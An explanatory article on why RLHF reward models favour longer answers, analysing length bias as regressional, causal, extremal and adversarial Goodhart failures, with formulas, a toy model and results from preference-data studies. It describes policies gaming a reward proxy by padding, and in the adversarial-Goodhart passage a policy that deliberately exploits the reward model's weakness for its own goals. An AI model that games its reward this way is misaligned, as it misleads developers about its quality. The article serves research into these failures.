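# Why reward models favour longer answers: length bias as a mixture of Goodhart failures

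## Reward models, length bias and Goodhart's law

A reward model gives each answer to a prompt a single score, which represents how much a person would like that answer. Developers train it on people's choices between answers, then use its scores to train a chatbot. Many reward models score long answers higher than their quality justifies, which researchers call length bias. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia. One answer is "The capital of Australia is Canberra." Another is "Great question! Every country has a capital city, and Australia is no exception. The capital city of Australia, to answer you directly, is Canberra." Both are correct and the longer one adds nothing useful, but a length-biased reward model scores it higher.

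Added words are padding if they carry no useful content and elaboration if they do. A reward model that scores elaboration higher may be working correctly. In practice, the two come mixed. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) shows a one-sentence answer about the benefits of regular exercise next to a lengthened version. The lengthened version has plenty of padding ("individuals may experience enhanced cardiovascular system functionality"), but it also mentions jogging and cycling, a figure of 30 minutes a day and the stress hormone cortisol, none of which appears in the short answer. Someone who wants to start exercising could reasonably prefer it.

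Any claim of length bias therefore depends on a standard for when a longer answer deserves a higher score. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) propose one for school mathematics questions. They don't require a reward model to be neutral towards length in general, but its scores should not differ because of length when the answers are equally correct. This standard is still debatable, since a longer correct solution may explain the steps better. Fein and colleagues also point out that the developers of several recent reward models curated their training data to remove the preference for verbose answers, so length bias should be measured in each model rather than assumed.

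### From preference data to a policy

The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the usual training procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), into four stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a language model on examples of good answers. The later stages build on this model.

Preference data consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label marking the one a rater preferred. The rater is often a person but need not be. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses three such datasets. In one, people chose between answers to open-ended questions. In another, the number of upvotes on Stack Exchange determined which of two technical answers counted as better. In the third, the label came from the instructions used to generate the answers, for example because one instruction told a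 language model to be unhelpful. In all three, the label shows which answer was preferred but not why. A long answer gets the same label whether a rater chose it because it was thorough or because it looked thorough.

Developers then fit the reward model to these marks. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

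$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $r$ is the score. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has an even chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it about 88%. The reward model is usually a language model with an extra output that produces one number, and training adjusts it so that the formula assigns the raters' choices as high a probability as possible.

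Any feature of the text that helps predict raters' choices can affect the reward model's score, and length is easy to pick up. Suppose raters chose the longer answer in 55 of 100 pairs, and the reward model could detect only which answer was longer. The best fit would then score the longer answer higher by $\log(55/45)$, or about 0.2, whether raters valued the added content or were merely impressed by the length. A real reward model processes the whole text and can attribute some of those choices to other features, so the score difference due to length itself may be smaller or larger.

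In the last stage, developers optimize the policy, the language model whose answers are to score well. Reinforcement learning does this by having the policy write answers, scoring them with the reward model, and adjusting the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The objective has two parts:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

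The first part is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy $\pi$ moves away from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty per unit of divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy close to the kind of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing into a single high-scoring answer.

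The penalty restrains length bias less as $\beta$ gets smaller. This objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy gives each answer its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model would write two answers equally often, and the longer one has the reward lead of 0.2 from above. At $\beta = 1$ the policy writes the longer one 55 times out of 100, the same share that the raters gave it. At $\beta = 0.1$ the share rises to about 88 out of 100. A slight preference for length in the data can therefore become a strong one in the policy, although training runs generally stop short of the exact solution.

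Best-of-N is a simpler way to optimize. The policy writes N answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one, without retraining the policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula $\log N - (N-1)/N$ for the KL divergence between the selected answers and the starting policy. This is about 1.2 for eight samples and 3.6 for a hundred, so the divergence grows slowly. Best-of-8 can never return an answer longer than the longest of the eight that the starting policy wrote. Reinforcement learning changes the policy step after step, limited mainly by the KL penalty and the maximum answer length.

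Direct preference optimization, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, inverts the exact solution to express an answer's score in terms of the policy's own probabilities, and puts that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. Training can then fit the policy directly to the preference data without a separate reward model, which is why Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, groups the method among the "direct alignment algorithms".

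### Raters, reward models and LLM judges

Three assessors compare answers in this procedure, and each may favour length for its own reasons. Human raters produce the preference data. The reward model learns from that data but makes its own errors, so it may reproduce any bias towards length, exaggerate it or, after heavy curation, reverse it. After training, developers often evaluate the new policy with a third assessor, an LLM judge, which is a language model that decides which of two answers is better. They report the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the new model's answer to a baseline's.

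A length bias in the judge can hide the same bias in the reward model. If training against the reward model has taught the policy to pad its answers, and the judge also favours padding, the win rate goes up and the training looks like a success. Singhal and colleagues caution that the simulated annotators in their own evaluation, a panel built from commercial language models, may have length biases too.

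Researchers therefore need human judgements for comparison. Bharadwaj and colleagues show the same pairs of answers to reward models, LLM judges and three human raters, and count how often the models disagree with the raters' majority vote. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between long-form answers, separates cases where people chose the shorter answer and the judge chose the longer one from cases where the reverse happened. This matters because a judge that errs equally in both directions is inaccurate but has no length bias.

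Human ratings are also an imperfect measure of quality. A tired rater may mistake a long answer for a careful one. Gao and colleagues list this gap between what labellers mark and what people want as a source of error beyond the one they study.

### Goodhart's law and its four types

The reward is a proxy, a measurable quantity that developers optimize in place of the quality they care about. The literature on problems with proxies is much older than language models, and *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) traces it to the economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s several central banks looked for monetary quantities that had a stable relation to inflation and made them policy targets, and in most cases the relation then broke down. In 1975 Goodhart concluded that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control.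 The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later. Thomas and Uminsky also give an example closer to reward models. Essay-grading software in American schools relies on features such as sentence length and vocabulary, and it gives good marks to computer-generated gibberish that contains enough sophisticated words.

Length bias involves two proxies for quality. The reward is one, and length is another within the reward. The harm can arise in more than one way. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four types of Goodhart failure, and the field mostly uses its vocabulary.

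Regressional Goodhart occurs because a proxy that correlates imperfectly with the goal also contains error, so selecting for the proxy also selects for the error. In the simplest model, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. Options with a very high proxy value tend to be good, but they also tend to have noise in their favour, so their true value is predictably lower than their proxy value. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of a basketball team whose managers draft players by height alone. The players will be better than average, but worse than the managers expected from their height. Similarly, someone who always keeps the longest of several drafts gets a better draft on average, but some drafts are long because the writer rambled, so quality improves less than length would predict.

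In causal Goodhart, the proxy correlates with the goal but does not cause it, so raising the proxy directly does not improve the goal. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a person who carries an umbrella to make it rain. Length fits especially well with a subtype that Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, as when a teacher raises the grades on a report card without teaching the students anything. Long answers may be better in the data because well-informed writers have more to report, so that being informed causes both the length and the quality, whereas padding makes an answer longer without adding information.

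Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization moves beyond the range of the observed data, and a relation between proxy and goal that was real within that range fails outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges, which may read too low in winds stronger than they can withstand, so the link between the reading and the damage changes where it matters most. For length, suppose that raters compared answers of 100 and 200 words and rightly preferred the longer ones. A policy that then writes 2,000 words has left the range that anyone checked. Every sentence in such an answer might be informative, but someone who asked for a date would still have been better off with just the date. Causal Goodhart can occur within the range that the raters saw, for example when padding an answer to 120 words doesn't improve it.

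Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent that exploits the proxy to pursue its own goals. In the standard example, which may be a legend, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. The equivalent for length would be a policy that had identified the reward model's weakness and deliberately padded its answers to pursue a goal its developers did not share. Gao and colleagues set this type aside in 2022 because they judged the models in their experiments too weak for such strategies, but that judgement may not hold for newer models. A better reason to give it a small part here is that length bias does not require it. If padding raises the score, ordinary training makes padding more frequent, even if no agent intends it.

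Manheim and Garrabrant link regressional and extremal Goodhart to selection among existing options, and causal Goodhart to intervention that changes the system. Best-of-N is almost pure selection. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. In theory, its exact solution only reweights answers the starting model could already have written, but in practice the policy may learn to write answers that model would almost never have produced. For length, the useful test is whether the extra words still come with whatever originally made long answers good.

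The types can also occur together. Demski and Garrabrant expect them to appear roughly in sequence as optimization grows stronger, with regressional Goodhart first, then causal, extremal and finally adversarial, and they warn against assuming the whole problem is solved once one type is gone. That warning applies to the length-controlled win rate, the usual remedy for length bias in evaluation, which uses regression to estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers had equal length. When a policy writes longer answers to earn more reward, is the cause regressional, causal or extremal Goodhart, or a mixture, and which of the three does controlling for length remove?

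## What theory predicts when length stands in for quality

Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate both extremal and causal Goodhart. In their extremal example, longer answers are always better within the training data, so the reward model learns that longer is better without limit. In their causal example, the reward model learns to use length as a feature, although length and quality are correlated only because both depend on how informative the answer is.

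Raters would tend to choose the longer answer in both examples, so the preference data would look much the same. At ordinary lengths, an extra paragraph improves the answer up to a point in the extremal example but never in the causal one. Gao and colleagues add in a footnote that overlong answers are "a real issue", and that in other experiments on similar prompts, optimized policies wrote very long answers where a short one would have been better. The footnote gives no figures, and either mechanism could explain the long answers.

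### Regressional Goodhart as a formula

Gao and colleagues also work out how large the regressional failure should be. Let $X$ be an answer's true quality, and let the proxy be $\hat{X} = X + Z$, where $Z$ is noise unrelated to quality. If $X$ and $Z$ both follow normal distributions, the average quality of answers with proxy value $\hat{x}$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X} = \hat{x}] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat{x} - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

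The bracket is the distance between the proxy value and its average, and the fraction is the share of that distance that reflects quality. If noise and quality have equal variance, the share is a half, and if the noise has three times the variance of quality, it is a quarter. The fraction is the slope of an ordinary regression line for predicting $X$ from $\hat{X}$, which equals their covariance divided by the variance of $\hat{X}$. The covariance is $\mathrm{Var}(X)$ because the noise is unrelated to quality. The formula also holds approximately for noise of other shapes, provided the noise stays within a narrow band.

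The fraction is always positive, so if regressional Goodhart were the only failure, choosing answers with higher proxy values would always raise quality, though by less than the proxy rises. Gao and colleagues instead found that quality rose at first and then fell. They infer that either the noise broke the formula's assumptions or another type of Goodhart failure occurred, and they expect extremal Goodhart to be the main cause. They expect causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in this kind of experiment, since in both cases the proxy rises and quality lags behind.

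### The curves behind the inference

Finding a peak takes quality judgements at many levels of optimization, which would be expensive to collect from people. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose score they treat as the true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, kept a tenth for validation, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, by best-of-N and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

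Two formulas fitted the results. Both use $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and its starting point:

$$R_{\mathrm{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

$R$ is the gold score, set to zero for the starting policy. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ (a different $\beta$ from the one that sets the KL penalty) differ by method and proxy. The linear term, $\alpha d$, is the gain from optimization, and the other term is a loss that grows faster than $d$. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it up to N = 60,000, so its fit beyond N = 1,000 was a real prediction. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right very near $d = 0$, where its slope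 would be infinite.

They interpret the linear term as showing regressional Goodhart. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to $d$, so the amount by which $\alpha$ falls short of the proxy's slope indicates how much of the optimization went into noise. They attribute the declining term mostly to extremal Goodhart. The reinforcement learning runs support this attribution, because $\alpha$ hardly depended on the size of the proxy model, whereas $\beta$ shrank steadily as the proxy grew. One would expect this if larger reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers.

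Suppose developers retrain the reward model $k$ times while training the policy, using fresh comparisons of the policy's latest answers. Under some simplifying assumptions, the formula implies a gain of $\beta d \log k$, all from reducing the declining term. In the case of length, the fresh comparisons would include overlong answers and could teach the reward model to score them lower, but they would not make length a less noisy sign of quality.

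The KL penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve but did not raise the gold score at any given KL distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

These curves are better evidence for a peak and a decline than for the causes. None of the experiments changed an answer's length while keeping its content, so the link between each term and a type of Goodhart failure is an interpretation. The gold scores also come from a reward model rather than a person, and any length bias in that model would count as quality in every one of these curves. Gao and colleagues print the best-of-N answers to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At N = 10 the selected answer was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. At N = 100 it was a sentence about a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher and the gold model much lower, at −0.34.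 At N = 30,000 it was a long sentence about a pothole, which the gold model scored above the sponge, at 0.55. Single questions are noisy, as Gao and colleagues point out.

### Errors with heavy tails

Gao and colleagues left open the possibility that unusual noise could explain the decline, and later work shows that it can. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of that value, which makes extreme values much more common than in a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, consider the same kind of proxy, the goal plus independent error, and study how keeping only the options with the highest proxy values affects the goal.

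The answer depends on the tail of the error. When goal and error are both normal, the goal keeps rising, as in the formula above. When the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution, the goal rises and then levels off. When the error follows a power law, which has a heavy tail, the goal rises, drops sharply and ends up where it would have been without selection. An enormous proxy value is then almost always the result of an enormous error, which a poor option is as likely to have as a good one.

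Selecting for length could raise quality at first and then lower it. Suppose most writers are moderately wordy but a few ramble at great length, regardless of how much they know. Keeping the longer of two drafts will favour well-informed writers, but keeping the longest of a million will pick a rambler, whose knowledge is probably average. The decline happens even though nobody padded an answer to win and no answer became worse by being long. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with a heavy-tailed error and a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal, keeping fewer than about the top half of the options may already be counterproductive.

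If the error is independent of quality, selecting on the proxy can lose its earlier gains but cannot push average quality below its starting level. A better answer always has a better chance of clearing any given threshold, so the answers that clear it are on average at least as good as unselected ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that this guarantee no longer holds when the error depends on quality. They construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, but has the heaviest tail where quality is worst. Selecting hard enough on the proxy then lowers quality without limit.

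Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) extend the argument to RLHF in *Catastrophic Goodhart* and find that the KL penalty also fails when the error has a heavy tail. Suppose a policy raises the combined probability of all answers with a reward above some very high value $t$ to $c/t$. The average reward then rises by about $c$. If the tail is heavy, such answers were not extremely rare in the starting model, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows. The policy can therefore have a very high average reward while behaving almost exactly like the starting model and being no more useful. If the error is independent of quality and has a light tail, loosening the penalty lets quality grow without limit.

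Real reward models seem to be on the safer side of this line. Kwa and colleagues had Meta's Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 short texts and scored them with the open reward model Starling 7B-alpha. The scores were approximately normal. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards and found none that a policy could exploit at a small KL divergence. Using the best string in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence larger than that of best-of-60,000 sampling. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it cannot rule out a heavy tail, and two reward models are a small sample.

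If the tails are light, the decline that Gao and colleagues observed needs another explanation, and Kwa and colleagues suggest dependence between error and quality. But dependence does not always produce a decline. Majka and El-Mhamdi show in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) that when goal and error are jointly normal and correlated, the goal still rises without limit, provided it varies more than the error. In a jointly normal model the average goal is a straight line in the proxy, whatever the correlation, so it cannot rise and then fall. A peak requires either a heavy tail or an error that behaves differently in different ranges. The second case is extremal Goodhart. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously*, this literature suggests that the main factor is how thick the tails of goal and error are relative to each other, though the proofs cover only particular families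 of distributions.

### A worked model of length

The following model uses invented numbers to show how the mechanisms differ when length is the proxy. Each answer has an informativeness $I$ and a verbosity $V$. In natural answers, meaning those written without any pressure from a reward model, $I$ and $V$ are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Length is $L = I + V$, measured from the average, so a negative length means a shorter answer than usual. The reward is simply $L$. Quality is

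$$Q = I - \max(0,\, L - 3)^2$$

Informativeness makes an answer better. Verbosity does no harm in itself, but length beyond 3 makes an answer worse for the reader, by an amount that grows with the square of the excess. Only about 1.7% of natural answers are that long.

| Answer | Reward | Quality | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural answers with $L = 2$ | 2 | 1 on average | Regressional |
| $I = 0$, padded from $V = 0$ to $V = 2$ | 2 | 0 | Causal |
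| $I = 0$, padded to $V = 5$ | 5 | −4 | Causal, then extremal |
| $I = 5$, $V = 0$ | 5 | 1 | Extremal |

Selecting natural answers with $L = 2$ gives the regressional case. Informativeness and verbosity have equal variance, so the fraction in the formula is a half, and these answers average 1 unit of informativeness and 1 of verbosity. Their quality of 1 is lower than their reward of 2 suggests, but higher than that of the average natural answer, which is about 0. Best-of-8 applies about as much selection as this, because the longest of eight natural answers has an average length of about 2.

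In the causal case, raising the verbosity of an answer with $I = 0$ from 0 to 2 increases the reward by 2 but leaves quality at 0, because the padding adds no information. If the padding continues to $V = 5$, the reward reaches 5 and quality falls to $-(5-3)^2 = -4$, since only padding beyond $V = 3$ lowers quality.

An extremal failure can happen without padding. If an answer with no verbosity grows only by elaboration, and its informativeness rises from 3 to 5, its reward also rises from 3 to 5. Its quality falls from 3 to 1, because the harm from the excess length outweighs the benefit of the added information.

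Selection alone can also make answers too long. For natural answers longer than 3, average quality is $L/2 - (L-3)^2$, which peaks at a length of 3.25 and falls back to zero at 4.5. Only about one natural answer in 1,400 is longer than 4.5, so best-of-N would need an N in the thousands to find such answers regularly. Average quality therefore peaks and declines even though both hidden properties in the model are normal. The model also agrees with the diagnosis of Kwa and colleagues, because the reward's error is $V$ plus the quality lost to excess length, and so is largest for the answers that length has harmed most.

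### Why selection and padding look alike

A natural answer with $L = 2$ and an answer padded to $L = 2$ have the same length and the same reward. Knowing one answer's informativeness would not be enough to tell which kind it was. Natural answers of length 2 have a mean informativeness of 1 with a variance of 1/2, so about 8% of them have an informativeness of 0 or less. A rater might reasonably think a wordy writer wrote a padded answer.

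A large collection of natural answers doesn't help either, because a rival model in which length itself improves answers produces exactly the same joint distribution of length and quality. In the rival, quality is half the length plus independent normal noise with variance one half, minus the same cost for length beyond 3. In both models, average quality rises by half a unit for every unit of length below 3, and raters would prefer the longer answer equally often. But padding an average answer by 2 units raises its quality by 1 in the rival model and doesn't change it in the original.

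More data of the same kind would not separate length from quality. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that many reward functions explain the same preference data equally well, however large the dataset, so a feature that merely accompanies quality can look like one that matters. They define a feature as spurious if it makes no difference to the average true reward once the prompt and the answer's other features are known. Length fits this definition badly because it reflects several influences at once. If it correlates with quality in the data, their method may conservatively class it as relevant.

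Curves of quality against reward, like those of Gao and colleagues, have the same problem, because their slope alone is not enough to tell noise from padding. In the original model, selecting natural answers gains half a unit of quality per unit of reward. A policy that got half of its extra length by selection and half by padding would gain a quarter of a unit. A policy that used only selection would gain the same amount if the variance of verbosity were 3 instead of 1.

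### Three tests

Each mechanism has a test that can detect it. The test for regressional Goodhart is observational. Researchers collect natural answers, have people judge their quality and check how quality varies with length. In the model, at lengths below 3, quality rises by 0.5 and reward by 1 for each extra unit of length. The difference between these slopes is the regressional error.

This error is also the easiest to correct. Demski and Garrabrant describe the remedy as a Bayes estimate, which accounts for noise in the proxy by moving each prediction towards the typical value. In the model, a reward of $L/2$ would correctly predict the average quality of natural answers at lengths below 3. But it would not lead to better choices, because it ranks the answers in the same order as before. During training with a KL penalty, halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty,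 so the policy moves in the same direction, towards length, but less far. A padded answer of length 2 would still receive a reward of 1 for a quality of 0.

Causal Goodhart only shows up when someone lengthens an answer without changing its content and measures the effect on both reward and quality. A higher reward alone shows that the reward model responds to added words, but people might value those words too, as they would in the rival model. In the original model, two units of padding raise the reward by 2 and leave quality unchanged, which is the sign of a causal failure.

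Keeping content fixed is difficult. The lengthened answer about exercise earlier contained new facts as well as filler. If an edit adds 2 units of verbosity and accidentally adds half a unit of informativeness, quality rises by half a unit, and the experimenter may wrongly credit the gain to length. A large edit can also mix an extremal failure into a test for a causal one. For example, adding 2 units of padding to an answer of length 2 takes it past 3 and lowers its quality by 1. Edited answers should therefore stay within the range of lengths common among natural answers.

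Testing for extremal Goodhart requires repeating the comparison at greater lengths and checking whether the relation between length and quality changes. In the model, two units of elaboration raise quality by 2 when added to an answer of length 0 and lower it by 2 when added to an answer of length 3, but the reward rises by 2 both times. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. The reward model may have learned a simplified relation that was accurate enough at ordinary lengths, or the relation itself may change at some point. The cost that begins at length 3 is a change in the relation itself. A reward model trained only on answers shorter than 3 could fit its data perfectly and still be wrong about longer ones.

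A fixed set of natural answers is a poor source of answers for this test. In the model, about 17 of every 1,000 natural answers are longer than 3, and excess length lowers their quality by about half a unit on average. Averaged over the whole set, the loss is less than a hundredth of a unit per answer. The policy that pads to $V = 5$ loses 4 units on every answer.

Lamparth and colleagues consider developers who remove one bias, such as a preference for length, from a reward model and then check the result on a fixed set of answers, called an audit distribution. They prove that the developers cannot tell from any score computed on that set whether the correction worked, moved the bias to another feature or lowered true quality, even if they know the true quality of every answer in it. Developers can distinguish these outcomes by measuring quality on the policy-induced distribution, the answers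 a policy writes after optimization, provided they also track other features such as confidence and flattery. Lamparth and colleagues recommend starting optimization from at least two different policies, because the answers it produces depend on the starting policy.

One answer can show all three failures. The answer padded to $V = 5$ has a reward of 5. Someone who had observed natural answers and extended the trend would expect a quality of 2.5. Someone who also knew from an intervention that padding does not help would expect 0. Its actual quality is −4, which only a test at that length would reveal. The gap between reward and quality is 9 units, of which 2.5 are regressional, 2.5 causal and 4 extremal.

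## What preference data and reward scores show about length

Preference data allows a rough version of the observational test, with raters' choices in place of true quality. The simplest statistic is the share of pairs in which raters preferred the longer answer. If length were unrelated to preference, this share would be about 50%.

Singhal and colleagues calculated it for their three datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons, Stack has 100,000 pairs ranked by upvotes, and RLCD has 40,000 pairs of conversational replies that a language model wrote under instructions to be helpful or unhelpful.

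For each dataset, the researchers trained a reward model from Llama-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and measured how often it agreed with the labels on pairs it had not seen. They also generated eight answers to each prompt, computed the correlation between length and score within each set of eight, and averaged the results. A correlation of 1 means the score rises with length in a perfect straight line, and 0 means there is no straight-line relation. Lengths are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

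| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the label | Human raters | Upvotes | Instructions to the writing model |
| Mean answer length in tokens | 169 | 236 | 45 |
| Longer answer preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model agrees with label | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

Longer answers win slightly more often in all three datasets. The difference is largest in RLCD, where raters' preference for length cannot explain it because no rater took part. The instruction to be helpful produced longer replies there. The difference is smallest in WebGPT, the only one of the three in which people compared the answers side by side.

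### From a mild tilt to a strong correlation

WebGPT's labels are close to balanced, yet the reward model trained on them has the highest correlation with length. Part of the explanation is that the two statistics measure different things. Suppose the score of an answer is $r = bL + u$, where $L$ is its length, $b$ is the reward for each unit of length, and $u$ is everything else that affects the score and is unrelated to length. The correlation between score and length is then

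$$\rho = \frac{b\,\sigma_L}{\sqrt{b^2\sigma_L^2 + \sigma_u^2}}$$

where $\sigma_L$ and $\sigma_u$ are the standard deviations of $L$ and $u$. The raters' tilt towards length affects $b$. But if the reward model has learned nothing except length, $\sigma_u$ is zero and the correlation is 1, however small $b$ is. A strong correlation therefore requires only a weak preference for length and little else to compete with it.

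WebGPT fits this account. Its reward model agrees with the raters 61.5% of the time, only about six points better than always choosing the longer answer. On Stack, the reward model beats that rule by about ten points, and its scores correlate less with length.

RLCD's reward model beats the rule of picking the longer answer by 17 points, yet its scores still have a correlation of 0.67 with length. The correlation was still 0.62 after Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, so the imbalance in the labels cannot be its only source. The reward model may have learned to recognize helpful detail, which tends to make a reply longer.

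A reward model can also favour length more consistently than its training labels do. Raters who prefer the longer answer 56% of the time still choose the shorter one in almost half of all pairs, but a reward model that gives even a small bonus for length always ranks the longer of two otherwise equal answers first. If scores and lengths are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, the longer of two answers has the higher score with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. The correlations in the table give about 76% on WebGPT, 69% on Stack and 73% on RLCD, whereas the longer answer is preferred in 56%, 60% and 63% of the labelled pairs. This comparison is rough, because the labels describe pairs from the datasets and the correlations describe newly generated answers.

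Best-of-N can turn raters' slight preference for longer answers into a much stronger one, even when the reward model's scores match the raters' preference exactly. It keeps the highest-scoring answer, however small its lead.

### What the reward models were confident about

To examine how the reward models learned, Singhal and colleagues also trained each one for five passes through its data and, after every pass except the first, recorded its "confidence" on each training pair, meaning the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the other answer. A large positive value means that the scores clearly match the label, a large negative value means that they clearly contradict it, and a value near zero means that the two answers score almost the same.

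The reward model's confidence stayed near zero on most pairs throughout training. Singhal and colleagues then grouped the pairs by average confidence and calculated how often the preferred answer in each group was the longer one. The preferred answer was usually longer in pairs the model got confidently right and shorter in pairs it got confidently wrong, so in both cases the model usually scored the longer answer higher. The pattern was strongest on WebGPT.

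A small number of easy pairs, in which length correctly predicts the preferred answer, may have a disproportionate effect on training. Such a group can exist even when raters prefer the longer answer only slightly more often overall. If raters preferred the longer answer in 90% of one tenth of the pairs and in 52% of the rest, the overall share would be about 56%, close to the figure for WebGPT.

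The grouping alone cannot confirm this explanation. Any reward model that scores longer answers higher will be confidently right when the preferred answer is much longer and confidently wrong when it is much shorter. Sorting pairs by confidence therefore also sorts them by length difference, even if the data contained no unusual group of easy pairs.

Retraining on subsets of the data gives some independent support. When Singhal and colleagues removed the pairs in the middle of the confidence range and retrained on the rest, the overall pattern was the same. When they removed the easy pairs from RLCD, the new reward model's confidence bunched more tightly around zero, as it had on WebGPT. They conclude more broadly that length dominates when a reward model fails to learn clearer features from most of its data.

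A larger reward model, with 13 billion parameters, was only slightly more accurate, so size was probably not the main limit on accuracy. A reward model trained on preferences for harmless replies agreed with 68% of the labels, so that task was hard too, but its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length. Harmless replies are often short refusals. Difficult data therefore does not always make a reward model favour long answers, and the direction of the bias depends on which lengths tend to be preferred in that data.

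### Do raters overvalue length?

Length bias can come from raters, who may prefer long answers more than their quality justifies, and from the reward model, which may favour long answers more than the raters do. Better instructions could reduce the raters' bias, but they would not stop a reward model from exaggerating an accurate preference for length.

Several studies find that people lean towards longer answers. *PARIKSHA* (2024), which compares human and LLM judgements on multilingual data, finds that people and LLM judges both chose the longer answer slightly more often, with a slightly stronger lean among people. The LLM judges chose the longer answer about 60% of the time when it was 40 to 100 words longer. Their lean weakened when the difference exceeded 100 words, possibly because very long answers in the languages studied contained gibberish.

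*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that overall quality ratings rose with length in words until repetition became a problem, then fell. Annotators who first checked answers for specific errors gave overall scores that correlated more closely with those errors, so the weight that raters give to length may also depend on what they have been asked to notice.

None of this shows that raters overvalue length. Longer answers may be better up to the point where they become repetitive, in which case the raters would be right to prefer them. Testing whether raters overvalue length requires a measure of quality that does not come from the same raters, and answers whose length and quality vary separately.

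*JudgmentBench* (2026) shows how hard the second condition is to meet. Its answers had intended quality levels, such as "excellent" and "good", but the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. People chose the better answer 66.9% of the time, too rarely for them to have been following length very closely, but the data cannot separate the appeal of length from the appeal of quality. In a follow-up, 12 of the original annotators compared excellent answers with new, longer versions of the weaker ones. *JudgmentBench* cautions that this does not isolate length bias either, because the longer versions may contain more useful analysis, and regenerating them may have changed their quality in other ways.

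### Does the reward model follow length more than its raters?

The best way to measure the gap between a reward model and its raters is to compare them on the same pairs of answers. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison. Its reward models were trained from two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B, on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which people chose the more helpful or more harmless reply. The preferred answer was longer in about 58% of the test pairs.

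The Qwen reward model agreed with the raters in 81% of the pairs where they preferred the longer answer and in 57% of the pairs where they preferred the shorter one. For the Gemma reward model, the figures were 81% and 48%. The Qwen model therefore favoured the longer answer in about 65% of all pairs and the Gemma model in about 69%, compared with 58% for the raters.

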